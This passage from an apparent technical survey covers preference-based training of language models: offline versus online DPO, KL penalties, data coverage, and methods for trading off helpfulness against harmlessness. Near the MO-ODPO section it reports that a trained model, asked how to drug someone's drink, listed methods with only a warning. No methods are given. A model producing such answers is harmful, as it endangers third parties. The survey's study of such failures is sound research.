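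The chat results are weaker evidence for the theory, because HyPO also penalised long responses in that experiment. Generating fresh samples also slows training. One pass through the chat data took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 hours with DPO. HyPO's win rate on summarisation was still below that of full RLHF with PPO, the most common reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose. Song and colleagues suggest that their theory may not explain all of RLHF's advantage, and that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

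### Harm that nobody measured

With several objectives, each leaked response has several unknown scores. In the household cleaners example, the refusal B (*y*₁) has a harmlessness of 0.9, the full answer A (*y*₂) has 0.2, and the response C (*y*₃) is untried. A policy that gives B 60% of the time and A 40% of the time has an average harmlessness of 0.62, which is acceptable if the developer requires at least 0.6.

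The flawed policy gives C 9.5% of the time, and C's harmlessness could be anything from 0 to 1, so the policy's average harmlessness is between 0.56 and 0.66. The policy still meets the requirement if C is the good response from the earlier example, with a harmlessness of 0.7, but not if C is the bad one, with 0.1. We can't tell which from comparisons between A and B, even if labellers judged each objective separately.

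The KL penalty limits this risk without measuring C's harm. If the combined reward is always between 0 and 1, RLHF can make a response at most *e*^(1/β) times as frequent as it was under the reference policy, however wrong the reward models for the separate objectives are. The same limit applies if C is an excellent compromise, so a developer who relies on the penalty for safety also gives up most of C's possible benefit.

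*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) analyses a fixed dataset with several sources of labels. Latham and Moharrami aim to serve a target population as well as possible while guaranteeing a protected group a minimum level of welfare. They estimate a reward for each source from comparisons of the reference policy's responses, then use an algorithm to adjust the weight on the protected group's reward, much as PEDI adjusts its direction. They prove a bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the minimum. For a given set of weights, the best policy is again the reference policy multiplied by an exponential of the combined reward, so it can't give a response that the reference policy never gives.

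### Changing only where the pairs come from

Comparisons between DPO and PPO change the training algorithm as well as the data. In 2025, Swamy and colleagues kept the algorithm fixed by using DPO for both the offline and online versions of a summarisation task. Both versions started from the same model and used the same human labels and settings. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries for each prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the original labels, and used the best and worst as a new pair. The online version's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the number of human labels.

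They argue that the KL penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the online and offline versions used the same penalty, adding an explicit penalty to DPO doesn't fully close the gap, and some methods perform well with no penalty for leaving the reference policy. The first argument is weaker than it looks. DPO's formula constrains the model only on the responses in its pairs. When the pairs come from the current model, it constrains the responses that the model has started to give, so the online version may also have had better coverage.

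Swamy and colleagues explain the gap by proposing that it is easier to learn to judge summaries than to write them. If so, the gap should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. In one of two tests of this prediction, they limited summaries to two words, and online training improved the win rate by only about one point. This result also fits the coverage explanation, because there are far fewer two-word summaries to cover.

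The other test is harder to explain by coverage. It replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. A reward model would need the human summary to predict this score, and with that summary available, writing a high-scoring one would be trivial. Online training gave no improvement in this test, although it did in a similar experiment where the summaries also came from the model and GPT-4o chose the winners. Switching to ROUGE-L removed the advantage of online training without making the summaries any shorter.

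These experiments are consistent with Song and colleagues' theorems. In Swamy and colleagues' equivalence proof, the reward model is as flexible as the policy, so it can be just as wrong about *y*₃ as DPO's implicit reward. Song and colleagues derive a difference because they bound the reward model but not DPO's implicit reward. Limited coverage and the difficulty of writing can both contribute to the gap, and the summarisation results suggest that coverage alone doesn't explain it.

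### When a model's own responses are worse training data

Online data don't help every model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, later published at the ICLR 2026 conference, trained several models with DPO on either an existing collection of responses or responses sampled from the model itself. PairRM, a model that judges pairs of responses, provided all the labels, so both datasets reflected the same judge. The table shows the change in the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percentage points:

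| Starting model | Existing responses | The model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Zephyr, after training on existing responses | +3.0 | +12.5 |

Sun and colleagues propose that a model goes through two stages. At first it rarely writes a good response, so pairs of its own responses contain little information about what a good one looks like, and it learns more from a varied collection. Once it writes good responses fairly often, it learns more from comparing high-quality ones. To separate the effect of quality from the effect of who wrote the responses, the researchers also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, which were better but less varied than the existing collection. These pairs raised the untrained Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, compared with 8.6 points when Zephyr had first been trained on the existing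 responses.

They also suggest choosing the data in advance by letting the judge compare the model's responses with the existing ones and using whichever wins more often. The model's own responses won 62% of the time for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, so the rule picks the model's own responses for Llama-3 and the existing ones for the other two, which is the better option in each case. The rule failed for a Zephyr model already trained on its own responses. That model's responses won 58% of the time, but another round of training on them raised its score by 5.5 points, while training on the existing responses raised it by 8.5.

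One simple interpretation of these results is that fresh samples cover what the model already tends to write, while an existing collection can cover good responses that the model doesn't write yet. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly concludes that online preference training mostly reshapes a model's existing behaviour, because it is limited to what the model produces. For example, if an assistant never writes a careful half-answer, labellers won't see one among its samples.

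### Collecting new labels as the model improves

Coverage can improve during training when new labels are available for each round. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO in which the current model generates each new batch of pairs and a labeller compares them. Each update moves the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch contains more of the responses that matter and is more informative.

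Let *C* be a coverage coefficient based on the features of responses, and let ε be the acceptable error in the policy's parameters. In the worst case, any method that uses only pairs from the initial model needs at least on the order of *C*/ε² labels. With new labels in each round, DPO needs on the order of

$$\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

up to logarithmic factors, where *R* limits how far the initial policy's parameters can be from the best ones. With *C* = 10,000, *R* = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is a million labels for the fixed dataset and about 39,000 for the online method, ignoring constants.

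The first batch must still contain on the order of *C* pairs, because it comes from the initial model in both cases. New labels can't compensate for a first batch without any useful responses. The paper therefore also considers an equal mix of the model's own responses and responses chosen in advance to be informative about every feature. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels needed no longer depends on *C*. But this design requires known features and a separate calculation for every prompt, which would be hard for an open-ended assistant.

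The proofs assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that the best policy is linear in the known features. They also assume that the labeller's judgements match what the developer wants. If the labeller is another AI model that tends to choose longer answers, the policy converges quickly to long answers.

### Why a strong penalty makes learning easier

PF-UCB relies on optimism to explore, and PEDI and OffMOB rely on pessimism to learn from logs. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF with a KL penalty needs neither. The learner fits a reward model to the labels and uses the best policy according to that model, without adjusting its reward estimates up or down for uncertainty.

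This works because the penalty limits the harm a wrong estimate can do. With rewards between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal gives each response between *e*^(−1/β) and *e*^(1/β) times as often as the reference policy does. This bounds the ratio for each response directly, which avoids the weakness in Song and colleagues' condition. If the dataset covers the reference policy, the number of comparisons needed for an error of ε in the penalised score is proportional to 1/ε, rather than 1/ε² as in ordinary offline learning.

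The constant in this result makes it much less useful when the penalty is weak. For Bradley-Terry labels, the constant includes a factor of (6/β)*e*^(2/β + 1), which is about 120 when β is 1 and about 8 × 10¹⁹ when β is 0.05. The supporting simulations used β = 1 and only six possible actions. The greedy learner did about as well as the optimistic ones, though its regret was slightly higher later in training.

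The result also depends on defining success as coming within ε of the best policy under the penalty. That policy can't give a rare response much more often than the reference policy does. If the reference policy gives the half-answer C one time in a million and β is 1, the best policy gives it fewer than three times in a million. A greedy learner can therefore meet this standard without finding out whether C is a good compromise.

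In *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) use the same property to choose which model writes the responses that people label. With a penalty, a policy must give the best policy's responses reasonably often to score well. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 1, a policy whose penalised score is within 0.1 of the best has an average coverage coefficient of at most about 1.9. Without a penalty, a policy can score almost as well as the best one while giving completely different responses, so its data may be of little use for learning about the best policy.

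A developer can therefore take several existing reward models of unknown quality, train a policy on each, and collect human labels on responses from whichever policy performs best. A poor reward model wastes some labels, but its errors don't become the training target because people still make the final judgements. This bound also grows exponentially as β shrinks. With several objectives, performance depends on how they are weighted. A policy that scores well when helpfulness counts most may rarely write the responses that a developer would need labelled if harmlessness mattered most.

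## What comparisons reveal about the weight of each objective

A developer who trains a model for several objectives has to know how each response scores on each objective and how much each objective should count. Preference labels can help with both, but most kinds help with only one.

Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness reveal how far one response leads another on each, but not whether a gain on one is worth a loss on the other. An overall label does contain a judgement about that trade. If labellers weigh the objectives and add them up, the Bradley-Terry probability that they prefer the first response is

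$$P = \sigma(w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2),$$

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are its leads on helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer who knows these leads can try to work out the weights from the labels. The weights needn't add up to 1 here. Their ratio shows how labellers trade one objective against the other, and their size shows how consistently they do it. Doubling both weights leaves the trade-off unchanged but makes the labels less noisy.

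Sometimes the weights come from a formula. *UltraFeedback*, a widely used dataset, contains ratings of each response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, plus an overall score. As *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes, developers turn these ratings into preference pairs using either the overall score or the average of the other four. With the average, a response rated (5, 5, 5, 2) beats one rated (4, 4, 4, 4), even though its helpfulness rating is two points lower. Inferring weights from such pairs would recover the formula's equal weights, which may not match any reader's preferences.

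### Pairs that always offer the same trade

Suppose that in every logged pair, one response is better by 1 on helpfulness and worse by 1 on harmlessness. The labels then depend only on *w*₁ − *w*₂. If labellers choose the more helpful response 62% of the time, this difference is 0.5. Weights of (2, 1.5) and (1, 0.5) fit the labels equally well, as do any others with *w*₁ − *w*₂ = 0.5. A million more labels on such pairs would make the estimate of the difference more precise, but they would not determine the individual weights.

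The table shows what the two sets of weights predict for other pairs. Each cell gives the weighted sum and the share of labellers who would prefer the first response:

| First response's lead (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Weights (2, 1.5) | Weights (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), as in the log | +0.5, 62% | +0.5, 62% |
| (1, −1.6) | −0.4, 40% | +0.2, 55% |
| (1, 0) | +2.0, 88% | +1.0, 73% |
| (1, 1) | +3.5, 97% | +1.5, 82% |

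For the pair with leads of (1, −1.6), the two sets of weights give opposite verdicts.

Assuming a total for the weights would remove the ambiguity. If they add up to 1, only (0.75, 0.25) fits the log, and the verdict on the new pair is +0.35. If they add up to 3.5, only (2, 1.5) fits, and the verdict is −0.4. The verdict changes sign at a total of about 2.17. Rescaling the weights after fitting them doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the weights that fit the log differ in their proportions. For example, (2, 1.5) puts 57% of the weight on helpfulness, while (1, 0.5) puts 67%.

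The assumption is about how noisy the labellers are. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) makes this explicit by multiplying the weighted sum by a separate number η, which is larger when labellers are more consistent. It measures success by the angle between the true and estimated weights, so the size of the weights doesn't matter. The two candidates here are only about 10 degrees apart. Relabelling the logged pairs can't determine η, because the labels identify only η times the difference between the weights.

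A new pair can settle the question if its leads are not a multiple of (1, −1). To tell the two candidates apart with a 5% chance of error either way, a developer would need roughly 120 labels for a pair with leads of (1, −1.6), 70 for (1, 0) and 35 for (1, 1). The last pair is useful even though one response is better on both objectives, because the share of labellers who choose the worse response shows how noisy they are. But if people make fewer mistakes on such easy comparisons than the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the developer will overestimate the weights. The pair with leads of (1, −1.6) takes more labels but tests the disputed verdict directly.

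Slight variation in the leads isn't enough in practice. Suppose half the pairs have leads of (1, −1) and the other half (1, −1.1), and the true weights are (1, 0.5). Estimating the weight on harmlessness to within 0.5 with 95% confidence would take about 13,000 labels for each kind of pair. If the second kind had leads of (1, 1) instead, about 40 labels for each kind would be enough.

### The cost of the wrong weights

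Suppose labellers' true weights are (2, 1.5), but the developer assumes they add up to 1 and infers (0.75, 0.25). If the same weights apply to the 0-to-1 scores from the worked example, the developer scores the full answer A at 0.725 and the good version of response C at 0.7, and trains the model to give A. Under the labellers' true weights, which put 57% of the total on helpfulness, C scores higher, at 0.7 to A's 0.6.

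*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a general version of this result. Suppose two weightings favour different responses. A model trained for one weighting with a weak enough KL penalty then does strictly worse under the other weighting than a system that applies the right weights when it selects a response. This is a reason to keep a separate reward model for each objective and apply the weights later, as OffMOB does.

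### Letting labellers decline to choose

The developer may not have separate labels for each objective. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies what can be learned from overall judgements alone if labellers can also answer "equal" or "incomparable". If labellers can't decide because objectives conflict, the answer "incomparable" is evidence about that conflict, and the usual practice of discarding undecided pairs loses it.

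In this model, the probability of each answer depends on the total of the leads and on how much the leads differ. A clear preference is likely when the total is large, and "incomparable" is likely when the leads point in opposite directions. The model has no separate weights, because an objective that counts double has leads twice as large.

Drago and colleagues prove that such labels identify the total, provided the logged pairs vary enough. With two objectives, the labels also identify the individual scores, except for two ambiguities. The first is which score belongs to which objective. Leads of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) produce the same labels, so the labels show that the objectives conflict but not which response is more helpful. A few labels for helpfulness alone would resolve this ambiguity.

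The size of the conflict is also ambiguous. Labellers who often answer "incomparable" may see large conflicts or may be sensitive to small ones, so the developer has to assume a level of sensitivity. If the assumed level is twice the true one, the developer will estimate the conflict at half its true size. A user who asks for the most helpful policy then gets the one that is best when helpfulness has 75% of the weight and harmlessness 25%. Every policy the developer finds is still Pareto-optimal, but the developer misses the policies at both ends of the front.

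With three or more objectives, the labels don't identify the individual scores. For example, leads of (1, −1, 0) and (1.15, −0.58, −0.58) produce the same labels because they have the same total and the same spread, even though the response is worse on one objective in the first case and on two in the second.

These results also require a log with many different comparisons. If the scores depend linearly on *k* features of a response, the log must contain at least *k*(*k* + 1)/2 distinct feature differences, compared with *k* for an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward. For 100 features, that is 5,050 instead of 100.

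### How Projection Optimization works

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, start from separate comparisons for each objective, which they argue are easier for people to make than overall ones. They combine the *m* scores into

$$\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^m \alpha_i r_i^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1,$$

where the weights α_i add up to 1. With *p* = 1 this is a weighted sum. Lower values of *p* give more influence to the objectives with low scores, and in the limit only the worst one counts.

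Maximising this directly would require new training whenever the weights or *p* changed. Xiong and Singh instead define a target set, which contains every value vector whose combined score is at least some number *c*, and move towards it in rounds:

1. Find the best policy for a weighted sum of the estimated rewards, with a KL penalty.
2. Estimate that policy's value vector and average it with those from earlier rounds.
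3. Find the point in the target set that is closest to this average. In the next round, give more weight to the objectives on which the average falls furthest short of that point.

The loop resembles PEDI's, and the final policy is again an equal mixture of the policies from every round. If groups of users have different weights, the target can be the set of value vectors that satisfy every group.

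The first step can take little compute, because the best policy for a weighted sum is proportional to the product of the best policies for the separate objectives, each raised to the power of its objective's weight. A developer can therefore train one model per objective and combine their probabilities without further training.

Xiong and Singh tested this version on Llama 2 7B with *p* = 0.5, using existing reward models. For helpfulness and harmlessness with equal weights, its result was 0.015 from the target set, compared with 0.103 for MOD, a method that combines the same models for a fixed weighted sum. For harmlessness and humour, the two methods were almost tied at three of the five weightings. Xiong and Singh supplied the weights in every test, so the results don't show whether the method can infer them.

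A curved rule also needs information that comparisons can't provide. If only the worst score counts, and the full answer A scores (0.9, 0.2) while the refusal B scores (0.3, 0.9), B wins by 0.3 to 0.2. If every harmlessness score were 0.3 higher, A would win by 0.5 to 0.3, but every harmlessness comparison would come out the same. Xiong and Singh avoid the problem by assuming that the average score of some baseline policy is a known constant on every objective. The constant doesn't affect which response is best under a weighted sum, but it can under other rules.

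### What the offline and online theorems require

In the offline version, the developer has *M* comparisons for each objective and runs *T* rounds. Xiong and Singh bound how much further the learned policy is from the target set than the best policy is. Up to logarithmic factors, the extra distance is at most

$$\frac{m^{3/2}\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{M}}\;\mathrm{poly}\!\left(e^{B'},\ \frac{1}{\lambda + 1/M}\right) + \frac{B\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{T}},$$

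where "poly" means some polynomial, *d* is the number of features, and *B* and *B*′ limit the rewards and the reward models' parameters. The number λ measures variety. For each objective, it takes the direction in feature space in which the compared responses differ least, and then it takes the smallest of these values over all objectives. One objective with repetitive comparisons therefore weakens the guarantee for all of them.

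If the data never vary in some direction, λ is 0 and the last argument of the polynomial equals *M*. The proof squares this argument, so the bound grows in proportion to *M*^1.5, and collecting more of the same comparisons loosens it. Even varied data give a weak bound when the number of features, *d*, is large. Each feature vector has length at most 1, so λ can't exceed 4/*d*. With 1,000 features, the squared term is at least 62,500 minus a small correction for 1/*M*.

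This requirement is close to global coverage, because λ includes directions unrelated to the best policy. The algorithm is pessimistic, in that it favours reward models under which even the best policy would score low, but this does not improve the bound. PEDI's bound, in contrast, depends only on uncertainty along the optimal policy's path.

A large λ wouldn't identify the weights either, because the helpfulness comparisons and the harmlessness comparisons could each be varied even if every gain on one objective came with an equal loss on the other. The offline theorem is unaffected because it takes the weights as given.

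In each round of the online version, people label two responses from the current policy. The algorithm is now optimistic, so it favours reward models under which some policy would score well. After *T* rounds, the extra distance is at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\;\mathrm{poly}\bigl(e^{1/\beta},\, e^{B},\, m,\, d,\, \dots\bigr)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}},$$

again up to logarithms. There is no λ, so the developer doesn't need a varied dataset to begin with. The KL penalty again limits how far the best policy can be from the ones that wrote the labelled responses.

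The proof's bound on the error in the weights has very large constants, including a factor of *e*^(8/β), which is about 3,000 when β is 1 and more than 10³⁴ when β is 0.1. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, offsetting the factor of 3,000 alone would take about nine million rounds, each with fresh labels.

The number γ also constrains the data, because on every objective the best policy's responses must differ from the reference policy's by at least γ on average. If training barely changes how funny the responses are, γ is close to zero, and the guarantee for the weight on humour is very weak.

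### Inferring weights from the objective people cite

The online algorithm learns the weights by asking each labeller which objective shows the greatest difference between the two responses. The labeller then says which response is better on that objective. Xiong and Singh assume that the probability of citing objective *i* is

$$P(\text{cite } i) = \frac{e^{\alpha_i |\Delta_i|}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_j |\Delta_j|}},$$

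and choose the weights that make the observed citations most probable. Merely counting citations would be misleading. If the leads are (1, 0.1) and the weights are equal, labellers cite helpfulness 61% of the time because the difference in helpfulness is larger. The formula corrects for this when the leads are accurate.

When pairs always offer the same trade, this method can identify the weights only by assuming their scale. If labellers cite helpfulness 62% of the time for pairs with leads of (1, −1), the formula implies that the weights are 0.5 apart. Weights of (0.75, 0.25), (1, 0.5) and (2, 1.5) all fit, and assuming that the weights add up to 1 selects the first. The same assumption selected the answer with overall labels, and the proof that the estimated weights converge also uses it.

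Under this assumption, even a labeller who puts all the weight on helpfulness should cite harmlessness for 27% of these pairs, because an objective with zero weight still contributes *e*⁰ = 1 to the formula. If labellers cite helpfulness 90% of the time, no weights that add up to 1 can fit, so the developer knows that the scale is wrong, although a rate below 73% wouldn't confirm that the scale is correct.

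Labellers may also cite whatever is easiest to notice or explain. Suppose the two objectives matter equally, but dangerous sentences stand out and double the odds that labellers cite harmlessness. Labellers then cite harmlessness for two-thirds of the pairs, and the method gives it 85% of the weight. Overall labels on the same pairs would reveal the mistake, since labellers would choose each response about half the time. Xiong and Singh's labellers judge only the objective they cite, so their data don't allow this check.

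### Scores for single responses

Numerical ratings can contain information that comparisons lack. Suppose raters give each response an overall rating equal to the weighted sum of its helpfulness and harmlessness scores, and the developer knows those scores. Two responses to the same prompt score (3, 2) and (2, 3). Weights of (2, 1.5) give overall ratings of 9 and 8.5, while weights of (1, 0.5) give 4 and 3.5. The difference is 0.5 in both cases, so comparing the two responses can't distinguish these pairs of weights, but the ratings themselves can.

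This fails if raters use a different baseline for each prompt, for example by marking everything lower when the question is unpleasant. With a baseline of 5 for this prompt, the second set of weights would also produce 9 and 8.5. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses the choice between two methods for developers who have numerical scores for several responses to each prompt. One method fits the scores directly. The other fits the differences between scores for the same prompt, which cancels any baseline but also discards everything else that is the same for all responses to a prompt.

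They prove error bounds for both methods and find that neither is always better. In a simulation without baselines, fitting the scores directly worked better in every run where the log contained at least a few of the rarer actions. When such actions were rare but the baselines varied strongly, fitting differences worked better.

They also tested both methods on 1,000 prompts, with responses from a small Llama model and scores from three existing reward models. The task was to pick the best response to each prompt held out from training. With 64 or more scored responses per training prompt, fitting differences had lower regret than the other method for all three reward models. With 512, its regret was 9.7% to 24% lower. Few developers could pay people to score 512 responses to every prompt, so the result applies mainly to scores from another model. The score differences also showed how much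 better one response was than another, whereas a preference label records only which is better.

### When the log records only a total

A total can add up a whole conversation as well as several objectives. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study logs that give each run one score, the sum of its unrecorded scores at each step. Their pessimistic algorithm estimates the step scores from these totals. For runs of *H* steps, the number of runs it needs to come within ε of the best policy is of order

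$$\frac{H^4\,C}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithms, where *C* is the coverage coefficient of the best policy. They also prove that some problems require on the order of *H*⁴/ε² runs even when *C* is at most 2. Doubling the length of a run therefore multiplies the requirement by 16. Ren and Xie attribute one factor of *H* to the missing step scores. Comparisons between whole runs give the same dependence on *H* and *C*, with larger constants.

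Totals can be enough because they constrain one another. If an assistant chooses between a full and a guarded answer at each of 20 turns, there are about a million possible conversations. But if the turns don't affect each other, the total for one baseline conversation and the difference each turn's choice makes determine every other total. A log with varied combinations of answers can identify these 21 values.

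The two-turn log from the worked example lacks that variety. It contains only *a* then *a*, with a total helpfulness of 0.9, and *b* then *b*, with a total of 0.3. When each turn had its own scores, the log identified the value of the compromise, *a* then *b*. From totals alone, the first *a* could have contributed anything from 0 to 0.9 and the second *b* anything from 0 to 0.3, so the compromise's helpfulness could be anywhere from 0 to the maximum of 1. The coverage coefficient is still 2, but Ren and Xie's guarantee doesn't apply because it assumes that one policy produced the log and chose each action from the current situation alone. This log mixes two assistants, each of which repeated its first action in the second turn.

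A run's overall outcome is much less informative when it isn't a sum over steps. For example, a conversation may count as harmless only if every turn is. Ren and Xie prove that when success requires every step to succeed, any offline learner may need on the order of 2^*H* runs of *H* steps, or about a million for 20 steps, even with good coverage. As with the combination lock, random choices almost never succeed, and the failures look alike.

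A log from a fairly safe assistant would be much more informative than this worst case. If each turn is harmless 99% of the time, independently of the others, 82% of 20-turn conversations contain no harmful turn. About nine in ten of the rest contain exactly one, so a developer could look for responses that occur more often in the harmful conversations than in the harmless ones.

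## Helpful and harmless assistants trained offline and online

People who use a chat assistant differ in how much they value helpfulness and harmlessness, and training a separate model for every weighting takes a lot of compute. Five methods from 2025 and 2026 are designed to offer many trade-offs, or better ones, with less compute. Two generate new responses throughout training, and the other three rely mainly on existing data. As in the experiments with Projection Optimization, the developer specifies the trade-off instead of inferring it from labels.

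### Putting the weighting in the prompt

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, trained a single model that reads the weighting in its prompt. Their method, developed at Google, is called MO-ODPO. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a weighting at random and round it to one decimal place.
2. Put a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2" in front of the user's question.
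3. Sample two responses from the current model.
4. Score both responses on each objective with a separate reward model, which sees the question but not the weighting.
5. Calculate the weighted sum of each response's scores, and label the response with the higher sum as preferred.
6. Update the model on this pair with the DPO formula.

The update depends only on which response has the higher weighted score, not on the margin. Suppose the model writes only the full answer A, which scores (0.9, 0.2) on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the refusal B, which scores (0.3, 0.9). With a helpfulness weight of 0.6, A wins by 0.62 to 0.54. With a weight of 0.9, A wins by 0.83 to 0.36, but the label is the same. These labels teach the model only to switch abruptly from B to A between weights of 0.5 and 0.6. If the model sometimes writes the good version of C, which scores (0.7, 0.7), then C beats both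 at weights from 0.4 to 0.7, and the model can learn a compromise.

The reward models learned from existing comparisons, so if nobody compared anything like C, its scores are only predictions.

Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model on two tasks. One was the helpful and harmless assistant, and the other was summarising Reddit posts, where the objectives were summary quality and consistency with the post. They compared it with four other methods that can follow any weighting:

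- Rewarded Soups trains one specialist model per objective with reinforcement learning and averages the specialists' parameters.
- ODPO Soups does the same with specialists trained by online DPO.
- P-MORL puts the weighting in the prompt, as MO-ODPO does, but trains with reinforcement learning.
- Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt and learns by imitation.

MO-ODPO's Pareto front, scored by the reward models at 11 weightings of the objectives, dominated those of all the other methods except ODPO Soups. The specialist models in ODPO Soups scored higher than MO-ODPO on their own objectives, but the models made by averaging them gave worse trade-offs.

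Because reward models can give poor responses high scores, Gupta and colleagues also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a separate language model, compare 1,000 responses. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3% to 15% higher than those of the other methods, with the smallest lead over P-MORL. However, the comparison used only two helpfulness weights in the prompt, judging responses on helpfulness at 0.8 and on harmlessness at 0.2. A model that could only switch between full answers and refusals might do well on this test.

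The published examples show how much responses can vary at one weighting. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, the model was asked how to get a bank job with a fake identity, and it explained the risks instead of giving instructions. When asked at the same weight how to drug someone's drink, it listed methods and added a warning. A model can score well on average over many prompts and still give some answers that no developer would accept.

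### Choosing which weightings to train on

MO-ODPO draws its weightings from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. All weightings are equally likely when α is 1, while lower values favour the extremes and higher values favour the middle. On the assistant task, a low α produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On the summarisation task, a high α produced nearly the same summaries at every weighting. Gupta and colleagues found good settings by trial and error.

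Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, adjust the distribution during training. Their method, MAESTRO, also puts the weighting in the prompt, but it updates the model with PPO. In each round, it first samples eight prompts with random weightings and scores the model's responses. It then shifts the distribution towards weightings with low scores, using the update

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta g_i},$$

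where *g*_i estimates how much the average score would rise if α_i rose, and η sets the size of the change. Finally, it trains the model on 64 prompts with weightings from the new distribution.

The reason is that an average, like OffMOB's average error, can hide poor results at some weightings. Training on the average favours changes that help most weightings slightly, even if they harm the users who already had the worst results.

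Lee and colleagues tested whether the choice of weightings matters by training the same system with three fixed distributions of weightings. The distribution concentrated in the middle worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs of objectives, though its improvement on harmlessness and helpfulness was modest.

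In the main experiment, all methods started from Llama 2 7B and used BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly unsafe questions. Over five runs, MAESTRO's average hypervolume (the size of the region its front covers) was 10.59 for harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 9.48 for the best alternative. MAESTRO scored 0.76 at its worst weighting, and no alternative scored above 0.41 at its own. MAESTRO took 9 GPU hours, while training a separate model for each of 11 weightings took 102. On summarisation, MAESTRO's hypervolume was practically tied with the best alternative, and three other methods had better worst-case scores.

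A model can score low at a weighting even when it needs no more training there. With only A and B available, the best achievable weighted sum is 0.9 at either extreme but only 0.58 at a helpfulness weight of 0.54. A perfect policy would therefore score lowest near the middle, and MAESTRO's objective would keep directing training there. Measuring the shortfall from the best achievable score at each weighting would be more informative, but estimating that score requires the separate models that MAESTRO is meant to replace.

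### Selecting responses near the front of the log

In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use existing responses to train 11 models, one for each weighting. They score all the responses in a dataset of 160,000 with the reward models and select those that no other response dominates. They then set these aside, select the undominated responses among the rest, and repeat until they have at least 550 in total. For each weighting, they fine-tune Llama 2 7B to imitate the 100 selected responses that match it best.

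To match responses to a weighting, ParetoHqD draws a line from the ideal point. If scores range from 0 to 1, the line for a helpfulness weight of 0.8 starts at (1, 1) and passes through (0.8, 0.2). Along this line, the shortfall on harmlessness is four times the shortfall on helpfulness, so the two weighted shortfalls are equal. With two objectives, the line therefore leads to the compromise that the Tchebycheff rule would choose, even where the front has a dent. Gu and colleagues confirmed this advantage on a subset of the data with a dented front, where selecting responses by their distance from the lines found some in the dent and selecting them by weighted sum found none.

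The method can't select a compromise that isn't in the log. If the log contained only full answers like A and refusals like B, the models could only learn to imitate those, however the objectives were weighted.

In a further stage of ParetoHqD, three of the trained models generate new responses to 10,000 prompts, the reward models score them, and each of the 11 models trains on 50 of the best-matching responses. ParetoHqD is therefore offline only in the sense that it collects no new human judgements. Generating these responses accounted for 83.5% of its computation.

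On the assistant task, ParetoHqD had a hypervolume of 0.75, compared with 0.63 for Rewards-in-Context, the next best method, and took 56 GPU hours instead of 132. It also had the lowest rate of broken responses, at 7% compared with 42% for Rewards-in-Context. Gu and colleagues counted a response as broken if it had fewer than five words or a phrase that occurs more than three times.

Most of the improvement in fluency seems to come from using a small, highly rated training set. Imitating the whole dataset produced broken responses 36% of the time. Imitating only the 100 responses with the highest weighted sums reduced this to 6.7%, and using the lines instead reduced it to 6.1%.

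The selection compares responses to different prompts, so a pleasant answer about gardening can dominate a careful answer about dangerous chemicals. The selected set may therefore contain answers to easy questions instead of good compromises on hard ones. The selection is also subject to the optimizer's curse, because choosing the top 0.3% or so of responses by reward-model score favours those that the reward models overrate.

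### Resolving conflicts between labelled pairs

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, a method for training without reward models. RACO uses pairs of responses with a separate label for each objective, and calculates a DPO loss for each objective. The gradient of a loss shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce that loss. The simplest approach is to follow the weighted average of the gradients, but this can make one objective worse.

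Suppose helpfulness has 80% of the weight, and the two gradients have length 1 and point about 127° apart. A small step along their weighted average reduces the helpfulness loss at a rate of 0.68 but increases the harmlessness loss at a rate of 0.28. RACO adds a correction and follows

$$G = g_w + c\,\lVert g_w\rVert\,u,$$

where *g*_w is the weighted average, *c* sets the size of the correction, and *u* is a direction of length 1 that favours the objective making the least progress. With *c* at 0.4, the helpfulness loss still falls at a rate of 0.51, and the harmlessness loss barely changes.

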